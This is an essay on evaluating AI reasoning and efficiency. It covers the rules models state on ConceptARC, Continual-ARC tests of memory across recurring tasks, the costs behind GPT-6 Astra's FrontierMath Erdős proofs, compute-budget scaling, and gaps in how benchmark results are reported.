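GPT-6 Astra's notes and low move counts in ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it had worked out how the games behaved. ARC's grid puzzles give less evidence of what a model worked out, because their scores count only correct answers. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined the rules behind models' answers by asking the models to write down a rule with each answer.

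### Stated rules on ConceptARC

The study tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a 2023 set of ARC-style puzzles meant to be easy for people. ConceptARC covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with ten tasks per concept and three new inputs per task, for a total of 480 inputs. Each model had one attempt at each input and returned a grid and a rule in plain English.

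The researchers sorted the rules by hand as intended, unintended or wrong. An intended rule expresses the idea the designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the examples for some other reason, and a wrong rule doesn't fit them. The researchers also sorted rules that people had written for the original 2023 study. For the results in the table, the models worked at medium reasoning effort, read the grids as text and could run Python.

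| | Inputs solved | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The last four columns are shares of the correct answers. o3 solved slightly more inputs than people did, but 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because almost a fifth of the people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving those out gives 9%. Counting them all as unintended or wrong, which is an extreme assumption, would give 26%, about the same as o3.

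The human score also depends on which attempts are counted. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports 91% for people and 25% for GPT-4 on the same benchmark. The 73% counts only first attempts, which probably explains most of the difference between the two human scores.

One of Claude's unintended rules came from a task in which the answer is a single cell with the colour found in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occur least often, sort their code numbers and return the second smallest. The numbers are arbitrary labels, so their order shouldn't matter. In an invented row 2 5 8, the intended rule and Claude's both give 5, but in 5 2 8 the middle colour is 2 and Claude's rule still gives 5. On the real test input, Claude's rule gave the correct grid.

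Beger and colleagues found that many of the models' rules relied on the digits that represent colors, so they replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&" in the public ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's score fell from about 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The puzzles were otherwise identical, so part of the original score depended on a familiar format. The drop doesn't show how often GPT-5.2 relied on numerical order, because unfamiliar symbols may also be harder for a model to read.

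### What more reasoning effort changed

The study tested o3 at low and medium effort. The next table, calculated from the published percentages, shows what kinds of rules o3 gave across all 480 inputs, whether or not its grid was correct. It omits a few unclassifiable rules.

| o3 reading text | Inputs solved | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 68.3% | 53.6% | 20.6% | 24.6% |
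| Medium effort | 77.1% | 54.6% | 28.3% | 16.9% |
| Low effort, with Python | 67.9% | 47.9% | 27.7% | 20.9% |
| Medium effort, with Python | 75.6% | 57.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |

With or without Python, more reasoning effort raised o3's accuracy by eight or nine points and cut its share of wrong rules by about as much. Without Python, o3 gave more unintended rules and hardly any more intended ones, but with Python, nearly all the gain was in intended rules. Extra reasoning therefore helped o3 find a rule that fit the examples, but the evidence that it helped o3 find the intended rule is mixed.

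Some of this could be noise. When the researchers ran 48 inputs three times each, o3's rule fell in the same class all three times for only 54% of them, although the overall share of rules in each class was stable. They didn't test high effort on ConceptARC, or any model newer than these three.

The pattern was different when o3 saw the grids as images. Without Python, more effort made no real difference to its accuracy (6.7% at low effort and 5.6% at medium). With Python, accuracy rose from 18.1% at low effort to 29.2% at medium, mainly because o3 used the extra budget to run more code. With Python at medium effort, it stated the intended rule for 40% of the inputs, so its accuracy understated how often it had found the rule. It had often misread the size of the grid or the position of an object.

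### Whether a stated rule is the rule used

A model could find its answer one way and then state a different rule. To check for this, Beger and colleagues compared each stated rule with the grid the model produced. In the text setting with Python, the rule and grid matched in 98% of o3's answers, 95% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's.

This check can't show which rule produced a correct answer when an intended and an unintended rule lead to the same grid. Claude might have picked the middle cell and then described its choice badly.

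Incorrect answers are more informative than correct ones because in those cases the intended and unintended rules produce different grids. At medium effort with Python, o3 stated an unintended rule for 52% of its incorrect answers, and its grids nearly always followed its stated rules. o3 therefore seems to have acted on many of these unintended rules, at least when it answered incorrectly.

Classifying the rules required judgment. When four researchers independently sorted the same 192 rules, any two of them agreed on about 85%. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because people saw coloured images while the models read digits. People given digits might also notice patterns in the numbers, but nobody has tested this.

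### Other uses of the same rule

A later benchmark tests understanding without relying on a description in words. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave five newer models the examples of an ARC task and asked for five things besides the usual output grid:

- Write a Python program for the rule.
- Judge which of five new pairs follow it.
- Invent a new pair.
- Repair a faulty pair.
- Work backwards from an output to a possible input.

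On the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the models passed all five tests on 21–58% of tasks, 25 to 52 points below their ordinary scores. Some of this gap comes from requiring five passes, since a model with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests passes all of them only 59% of the time. Chance also affects which tasks a model passes. GPT-5.4 passed 185 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both.

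Beger and colleagues found that models often contradicted their own rule even when they had written it correctly as a program. A model that states a rule correctly may therefore fail to apply it elsewhere. They mostly used low reasoning effort to save money, so larger budgets might reduce these contradictions.

Another approach is to give each task more inputs, so that a wrong rule is less likely to pass by luck. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new tasks with ten inputs each. The best of the open-weight models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the inputs but got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the tasks. Copying mistakes could explain part of this gap, because a model that knows the rule but makes a copying mistake in 5% of its grids would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

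Both follow-ups share authors with the original study, so they aren't independent replications. They do suggest that its main point holds for newer models.

### A stream of returning tasks

Even a model that finds the intended rule may retain nothing from it once the task is over. In 2019, Chollet suggested a version of ARC in which the test-taker could keep requesting examples and submitting answers, with a score that depended on how much of this feedback it used. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) built such a test in *Continual-ARC* and added tasks that recur.

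The main stream uses 25 public tasks from ARC-AGI-1. Each task appears eight times, each time with a new input, for 200 puzzles in total. A program generates the inputs, so an old answer is never correct for a new puzzle. About four tasks are active at any time. A task appears in a short burst, then returns after a gap of up to 141 puzzles.

For each puzzle, the system sees the name of the task and the new input, but no examples. It can request up to eight examples and make up to eight wrong attempts, with a one-point penalty for each. If it fails to solve the puzzle, its total penalty is 16 points, no matter how few examples it requested.

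After the stream, the researchers freeze the system so that it can't learn any more, and give it two final tests of 100 puzzles each. One measures memory with new inputs for the 25 tasks the system has already seen. The other measures whether it has got better at new tasks, using 100 that weren't in the stream.

### Comparing a learner with its reset

The researchers also run each system with its memory wiped before every task. If a system does as well without its earlier experience, it solved each task from scratch and kept nothing from earlier ones. In the invented example below, one task appears four times, and both systems solve it every time.

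| Points spent | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| System A, reset each time | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| System B | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| System B, reset each time | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Both systems would get an ordinary ARC score of 100%. But only System B needs less compute over time, and it loses that advantage when its memory is wiped. A system that uses test-time training and then discards the updated weights would look like System A, however much it had learned within each puzzle.

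Lenton and colleagues turn the comparison into a share learned. If $C$ is what the learner spent, $C_0$ what its reset version spent, and $C^*$ what it would have spent with perfect memory, then

$$L=\frac{C_0-C}{C_0-C^*}.$$

A system with perfect memory uses as many points as the reset on its first visit to a task and none afterwards. In the example, its total is 4 points, so the share learned is $(16-16)/(16-4)=0$ for System A and $(16-8)/(16-4)=67\%$ for System B. The share is negative if a system does worse with its memory than without it. For the final tests, the researchers report the percentage by which the learner's total was below its reset's.

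Checking only whether compute use falls would be less reliable, because the later inputs might be easier. In the real stream they seem to have been harder, since a model with no memory used more compute on returning tasks than on first visits, by 3 to 16% of the maximum budget.

### What the learners kept

Most of the experiments used two open-weight models, the small Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash, with four kinds of memory:

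- **Example cache:** software saves the examples a model has bought and shows them again for free.
- **Program library:** software saves a Python program for each task once it reproduces the examples, and runs it when the task returns.
- **Notes:** the model works in prime-agent, a harness that lets it run code and write notes for later. In some runs, expert instructions tell it to save and reuse a program for each task.
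- **Weight training:** Qwen works in the same harness, and its weights change between puzzles so that it imitates what GLM would have done in the situations Qwen met.

| Model and memory | Share learned in the stream | Saved on tasks from the stream | Saved on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, example cache | 41% | 44% | −2% |
| GLM, program library | 68% | 81% | 5% |
| GLM, own notes | 12% | 12% | 0% |
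| GLM, notes with expert instructions | 62% | 74% | 7% |
| Qwen, example cache | 31% | 37% | −1% |
| Qwen, program library | 43% | 65% | 3% |
| Qwen, own notes | −2% | −1% | −1% |
| Qwen, notes with expert instructions | 5% | 3% | −1% |
| Qwen, weight training | 43% | 57% | 29% |

Only weight training gave a saving clearly above zero in the last column. The program library worked very well on repeated tasks but did not help with new ones, since a program for one task rarely solves another.

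Accuracy alone would not have shown most of these differences. In the second half of the stream, when GLM had already seen every task, it solved 94% of the puzzles with its own notes and 93% with its notes wiped. With expert instructions it solved 99%, and the cost per solved puzzle was about a third of the cost with its own notes.

GLM's own notes helped so little partly because prime-agent rarely showed it the right one. GLM wrote down a rule for each of the 25 tasks, but prime-agent showed at most six notes per puzzle and chose them before the task was known. The right note appeared on 40 of the 154 occasions when one existed. GLM used 10.6% of the budget on those 40 occasions and 23.7% on the other 114. The share learned therefore measures the model and its software together, and a low share can mean that the software didn't retrieve something the model had learned.

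GLM's savings from using its own notes also varied by run. It saved 29% and 37% on familiar tasks in two repeats of the stream, and a measurable 8% on new tasks over all three runs.

GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model, showed no measurable savings in any of three harnesses without being told what to store. At high effort with expert instructions, it saved 62–72% on familiar tasks. The researchers also built streams for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 but call those results preliminary. They ran Kimi K3.1 Pro on both, apparently with no measurable savings, since they report that only GLM saved anything without being told what to store.

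Weight training raised the share of new tasks that Qwen solved in the harness from 19% to 49%. Some of this improvement came from learning to operate the harness, which had made the untrained model worse. Without the harness, the untrained model solved about 32% of the new tasks and used about 73% of the budget. The trained model used 60% of the budget on new tasks, which is about 17% less than the untrained model used without the harness and 29% less than it used with the harness.

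### What the costs leave out

Continual-ARC deducts points for requested examples and wrong answers but not for computation, so a system can think for any length of time or test thousands of programs on an example it has already requested. This can improve its results on each puzzle, but it also helps the reset version, so the improvement doesn't count as learning. Lenton and colleagues record tokens, time and dollars but leave them out of the score because they know of no fair way to equate a weight update with a hundred thousand tokens of text.

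The omission matters most for weight training. Training during the 200-puzzle stream took 263 GPU-hours and cost $1,182, and GLM's advice cost another $71, or about $6 per puzzle in total. Much of the training was wasted, since 152 of the 177 rounds left the model unchanged. Qwen also learned from 21,047 of GLM's replies without using any points. Under Chollet's definition, those replies count as experience, so the 29% saving doesn't show that Qwen learned efficiently from the stream alone.

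The results come mostly from fairly small models on the easiest version of ARC. The tasks are public and may have been in the models' training data, although the reset version had the same advantage. A system sees the name of the task each time, so it doesn't have to recognise that an old problem has come back. Several of prime-agent's built-in tools failed to load in the main runs, but replays with the tools working showed no clear difference. The uncertainty ranges for weight training don't cover variation between separate training runs. The researchers keep a private set of 50 new rules for outside developers who want their results verified.

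## What each kind of budget lets a score show

Most of the tests so far, including Continual-ARC, limit only one resource, so a system can compensate by using more of the others. The table compares five kinds of budget on this basis.

| Budget | Example | What stayed free | What a high score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | o3 with 1,024 samples per task | Everything | The system can solve such tasks if someone pays enough | Whether single attempts got any better |
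| Dollar limit | $10,000 for a run on ARC's semi-private tasks | Number and length of attempts | The system solves this many tasks for the money, at current prices | How much computation it used |
| Fixed hardware | 12 hours on four L4 chips | Training, synthetic puzzles, design | A prepared system needs little computation during the test | How much preparation it needed |
| Limit on actions | ARC-AGI-3 | Thinking and simulation between moves | The system learned from few observations | How much computation it used |
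| Score-cost curve | GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort | Training, choice of harness | How much extra spending helps, and which system leads at a shared cost | Why the score changes with spending |

None of these budgets covers training, so the scores don't show how familiar the tasks were to the system. Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones, because the system may have run out of whatever the budget limits.

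### Sixty-eight open problems

ARC's designers know the answers to their tasks, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has built a test from problems that nobody had solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the test's 68 conjectures, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 still open, looking for the most interesting and difficult.

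A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. No proof was known in August 2026, so a model couldn't recall one, although a solution might still be a small variation on known methods. The proof checker also verifies answers much better than an ARC task's examples do. Barring bugs in Lean itself, a wrong proof can't pass, so extra attempts can only add real solutions.

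In the benchmark run, five models each got one attempt per conjecture. An attempt ended when the model had spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, numbers 74 and 126 in Bloom's catalogue. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

All five models had the same problems, tools and allowance, so heavier spending can't explain Astra's lead. But two successes against none is weak evidence by itself. If Astra and one of the other models were equally good and solved two conjectures between them, Astra would solve both about one time in four. Repeat attempts make the lead more convincing. Astra solved conjecture 74 in all six attempts and conjecture 126 in all four, and never spent more than $271 on either. A model of equal ability would very probably have solved at least one of them on its first try.

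The result also depends on the spending limit Epoch AI set. The two solutions in the benchmark run cost $218 and $247. With a limit of $200, all five models would have scored zero, unless Astra had worked faster on a smaller budget.

Token prices also affected the score. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software used Sol's, which were about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran on to between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the actual prices. This removed Astra's credit for a third conjecture, number 1, which it had disproved for $405. At Sol's prices, the same tokens would have cost between $200 and $225, and Astra would have scored three out of 68. Equal dollar budgets also gave Sol about twice as many tokens as Astra.

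### What the $220,000 covers

Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra alone, using larger allowances and varying the software around the model. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the solutions over all attempts, including the benchmark run:

| Conjecture | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
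| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

These five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing, including failed attempts. The 14 successful attempts together cost about $4,600, or 2% of the total. Most of the rest presumably went on 56 conjectures that Astra attempted two to five times each, 172 attempts in all, without solving any.

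Adamczewski and Bloom compare the $220,000 with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, which matches 68 attempts at the intended $300 each. At Astra's actual prices, the run must have cost $36,000 to $38,000, because its 65 failed attempts overran the limit. Astra also solved number 1 during that run, but the solution cost too much to count. If the $220,000 includes the benchmark run, as the wording suggests, then more than $180,000 spent on further attempts added only solutions to numbers 548 and 571.

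An open-ended campaign like this can show that something is possible. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls AI's contributions to research mathematics an "existence proof", and the term fits here. One verified solution shows that Astra can solve number 571, however many other attempts failed. But the campaign can't show that Astra is better than Sol at this level of spending, because Epoch AI didn't spend $220,000 on Sol. Five out of 68 isn't a success rate either, since some conjectures got more attempts than others.

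By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. These solutions show that the problems could be solved, but comparing them with Astra's results would require knowing how many problems OpenAI's system attempted and at what cost. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on how results are reported in AI mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

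A failure at $300 is also ambiguous, because the allowance must cover writing the proof in Lean as well as finding it. Epoch AI gives an extreme example from another Erdős problem. An OpenAI model's proof took 18 pages in prose, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a result that the prose version could cite.

### Scores over a range of budgets

Testing models at many budgets avoids having to pick one limit that might hide a difference. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, did this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks and added earlier results from cybersecurity tests. Their token limits were far above the usual ones:

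| Benchmark | Usual limit per attempt | Limit in this study | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 tokens | 10 million | 625 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 78 |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics problems | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 10 |

The models used compaction on long attempts and could submit up to 999 answers in each. Larger budgets raised scores substantially on several benchmarks, including FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and the cybersecurity tasks. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that testing at one small budget may understate progress, and that this error may grow as models improve.

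Some of these curves come from an unusually favourable version of the experiment, in which the testers told the model after each submission whether it was right and ended the attempt at the first correct answer. That score is close to coverage, because the testers used their answer key to pick out the correct submission. A user with a new problem has no answer key, so McFadyen and colleagues also ran a version in which the model was told only that its answer had been saved.

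A curve that levels off can also mislead. The model may have reached the limit of its ability, but a time limit or poor memory handling can produce the same shape. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that changing the harness can raise the score and lower the cost.

### Three views of an expensive success

ARC Prize writes on its leaderboard that true intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". Vahdati and colleagues explain that, by this standard, a system that reaches high accuracy only at massive expense does not demonstrate human-like intelligence.

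People who assess risk have less reason to discount an expensive success, because the cost limits who could use an ability but doesn't make it less real. If a model can break into a network using 100 million tokens, an attacker with enough money can pay for them. McFadyen and colleagues want scores at both large and small budgets, because the large ones indicate what well-funded groups could do and the small ones indicate what almost anyone could do.

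Others, including Kapoor and colleagues in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), want to compare systems at matched cost. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, explains the reasoning. A new method is an improvement if it scores higher on the same budget or reaches the same score on a smaller one. If it scores higher on a larger budget, a reader can't tell whether the method or the larger budget made the difference. The survey cites tests in which web agents with extra memory and skill modules rarely beat a plain agent that had the same number of tokens.

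By ARC Prize's standard, the $220,000 spent on the Erdős campaign counts against Astra. A risk assessor would record that Astra can solve five Erdős problems and ask who could afford to do it again. Someone who wants to compare models at equal cost would ask what Sol could have done with the same money.

Risk assessment and matched comparison are fairly easy to combine, and McFadyen and colleagues call for both. ARC Prize's position is harder to reconcile with these two approaches because it is about what intelligence is, and knowing which comparisons are useful doesn't answer that question.

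### Whether computation belongs in the definition

Chollet's 2019 formula has no term for computation, although he listed it as a possible addition. The best argument for adding one comes from imagining a program that tries every possible rule, shortest first, until one fits the examples. The program needs no training and no more examples than a person does. Given unlimited time, it would score very well on the formula, even though it can't tell a promising rule from a hopeless one. If that ability is part of intelligence, the formula needs a term for computation.

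Knoop and Chollet contrasted the thousands of programs in Greenblatt's search with the couple of rules that a person considers. A good objection is that people are aware of only some of what their brains do, and a brain may have rejected many other rules before those two came to mind. This means that the brain's computation has to count as well, not that computation is irrelevant. Nobody knows how many operations a brain performs on an ARC task, so for now the comparison can't be exact.

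A different objection is that prices can change when a model's abilities don't. In March 2025, ARC Prize multiplied its cost estimate for o3's runs by ten, which would have made the model less intelligent under a definition based on dollars. The same problem arises with number 1 in the Erdős set, where Astra's score depended on whose prices applied. This objection rules out using money in the definition, but not counting computation.

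Energy is a possible compromise. Ding and colleagues report a proposal to state the joules used per token, partly because list prices vary more than tenfold between providers. Energy is a physical quantity that can be measured for brains as well as chips. But newer chips use less energy for the same operations, so this measure also changes when the model doesn't. High energy use doesn't necessarily mean a thorough search, either. In one comparison that Ding and colleagues cite, four agent frameworks using small models differed ninefold in energy use, but they solved almost nothing and used most of the energy in unproductive loops.

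Whether to count computation also depends on what the measure is for. A robot in an unfamiliar building may have an hour to think but only one chance to open the right valve, so it mainly needs to learn from few observations. A system answering thousands of people a minute needs to use little computation. If a single number combined the two, readers couldn't tell whether a system was good at learning from few observations or at using little computation. Chollet's original suggestion of separate terms for information and computation therefore seems better than merging them.

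### What a person costs

ARC Prize often compares the cost of an AI system with that of a person. When it reported o3's scores, it noted that it had paid people roughly $5 per ARC-AGI-1 task and that they had used "mere cents in energy". At about 30 seconds per task, $5 works out to $600 an hour, so the payment presumably covered much more than thinking, such as the trouble of taking part.

The next table shows how much the comparison depends on what is counted, assuming that a brain uses 20 watts and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

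| Human cost of one task | o3 with 6 samples, at $26 | Gemini 3 Flash, at $0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| $5, ARC Prize's payment | 5 times the human cost | 1/29 of the human cost |
| $0.125, for 30 seconds at $15 an hour | 208 times | 1.4 times |
| $0.000025, for the brain's energy | 1 million times | 6,800 times |

Gemini 3 Flash is either far cheaper than a person or thousands of times more expensive, depending on how the person's cost is measured. The bottom row is unfair to the models because it compares the price of electricity with a retail price that also covers chips, staff and profit. A fair comparison would need the energy each model used, which ARC Prize doesn't list.

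Vahdati and colleagues' claim that even the most efficient leading models cost 20 to 40 times as much as human cognitive effort can't be true if human effort costs $5 per task, since Gemini 3 Flash cost 17 cents. Wages are also a poor measure of thought, because they depend on where people live and what other work they could get. The same person solving the same puzzle in the same way would be paid more in a rich city than in a poor one.

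The usual human score of 100% also required a larger budget than one person's pay. Vahdati and colleagues report that panels of people solved every ARC-AGI-2 task, while the average test-taker scored 60%. The panel's score resembles coverage, because it combines the successes of several people. A chart that plots 100% at the cost of one person therefore understates what that score cost, and the average person's score would be a better match.

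### How often results state their cost

Readers can interpret a cost only if testers publish it, and testers of AI agents often don't. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* with two reports that gave the same model scores about ten points apart on a software benchmark. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell which report to rely on, because the software around the model was different in each.

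They then examined eight papers that introduced well-known agent benchmarks and four that introduced older, simpler ones. They gave each paper zero, half or full marks on five points:

- The exact version of the benchmark.
- The harness.
- The model's settings.
- The cost.
- A breakdown of failures.

The agent papers averaged 0.38 out of 1 and the older papers 0.66. All eight agent papers scored zero for cost, though one of them, *AgentBench*, gave the approximate number of calls to the model, and a more lenient auditor might have given it half marks for that.

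One person did this small audit, which Moghadasi and Ghaderi call a pilot. It covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so it doesn't show how companies report later results on them.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers far more results, about 102,000 from 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. These settings include the prompt template and the maximum number of tokens, but not cost itself. Reuel and colleagues collected the records largely automatically, so some missing settings may be available elsewhere.

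Independent checks were also rare, since 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Missing settings would make such differences hard to explain.

### What a result has to state

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's form covers most of what a reader needs. It doesn't ask about training on similar tasks, which matters more for a novelty test than for most benchmarks. To interpret a score on a novelty test, a reader needs to know:

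- which version and set of tasks the testers used, and how many tasks it contains
- which model they ran, at what reasoning effort and on what date
- what the harness let the model remember, which tools it provided, and whether the model learned that an answer was wrong
- how many attempts the model made at each task, including failed ones, and how the system chose its final answer
- how many tokens and how much time the run took, and the price per token behind any dollar figure
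- what limits applied, and how the testers scored tasks that reached them
- whether the developer had trained the model on the test's public tasks or on similar ones

Testers who can run the benchmark more than once should also vary the compute budget, and include at least one budget they have already used to test an older model.
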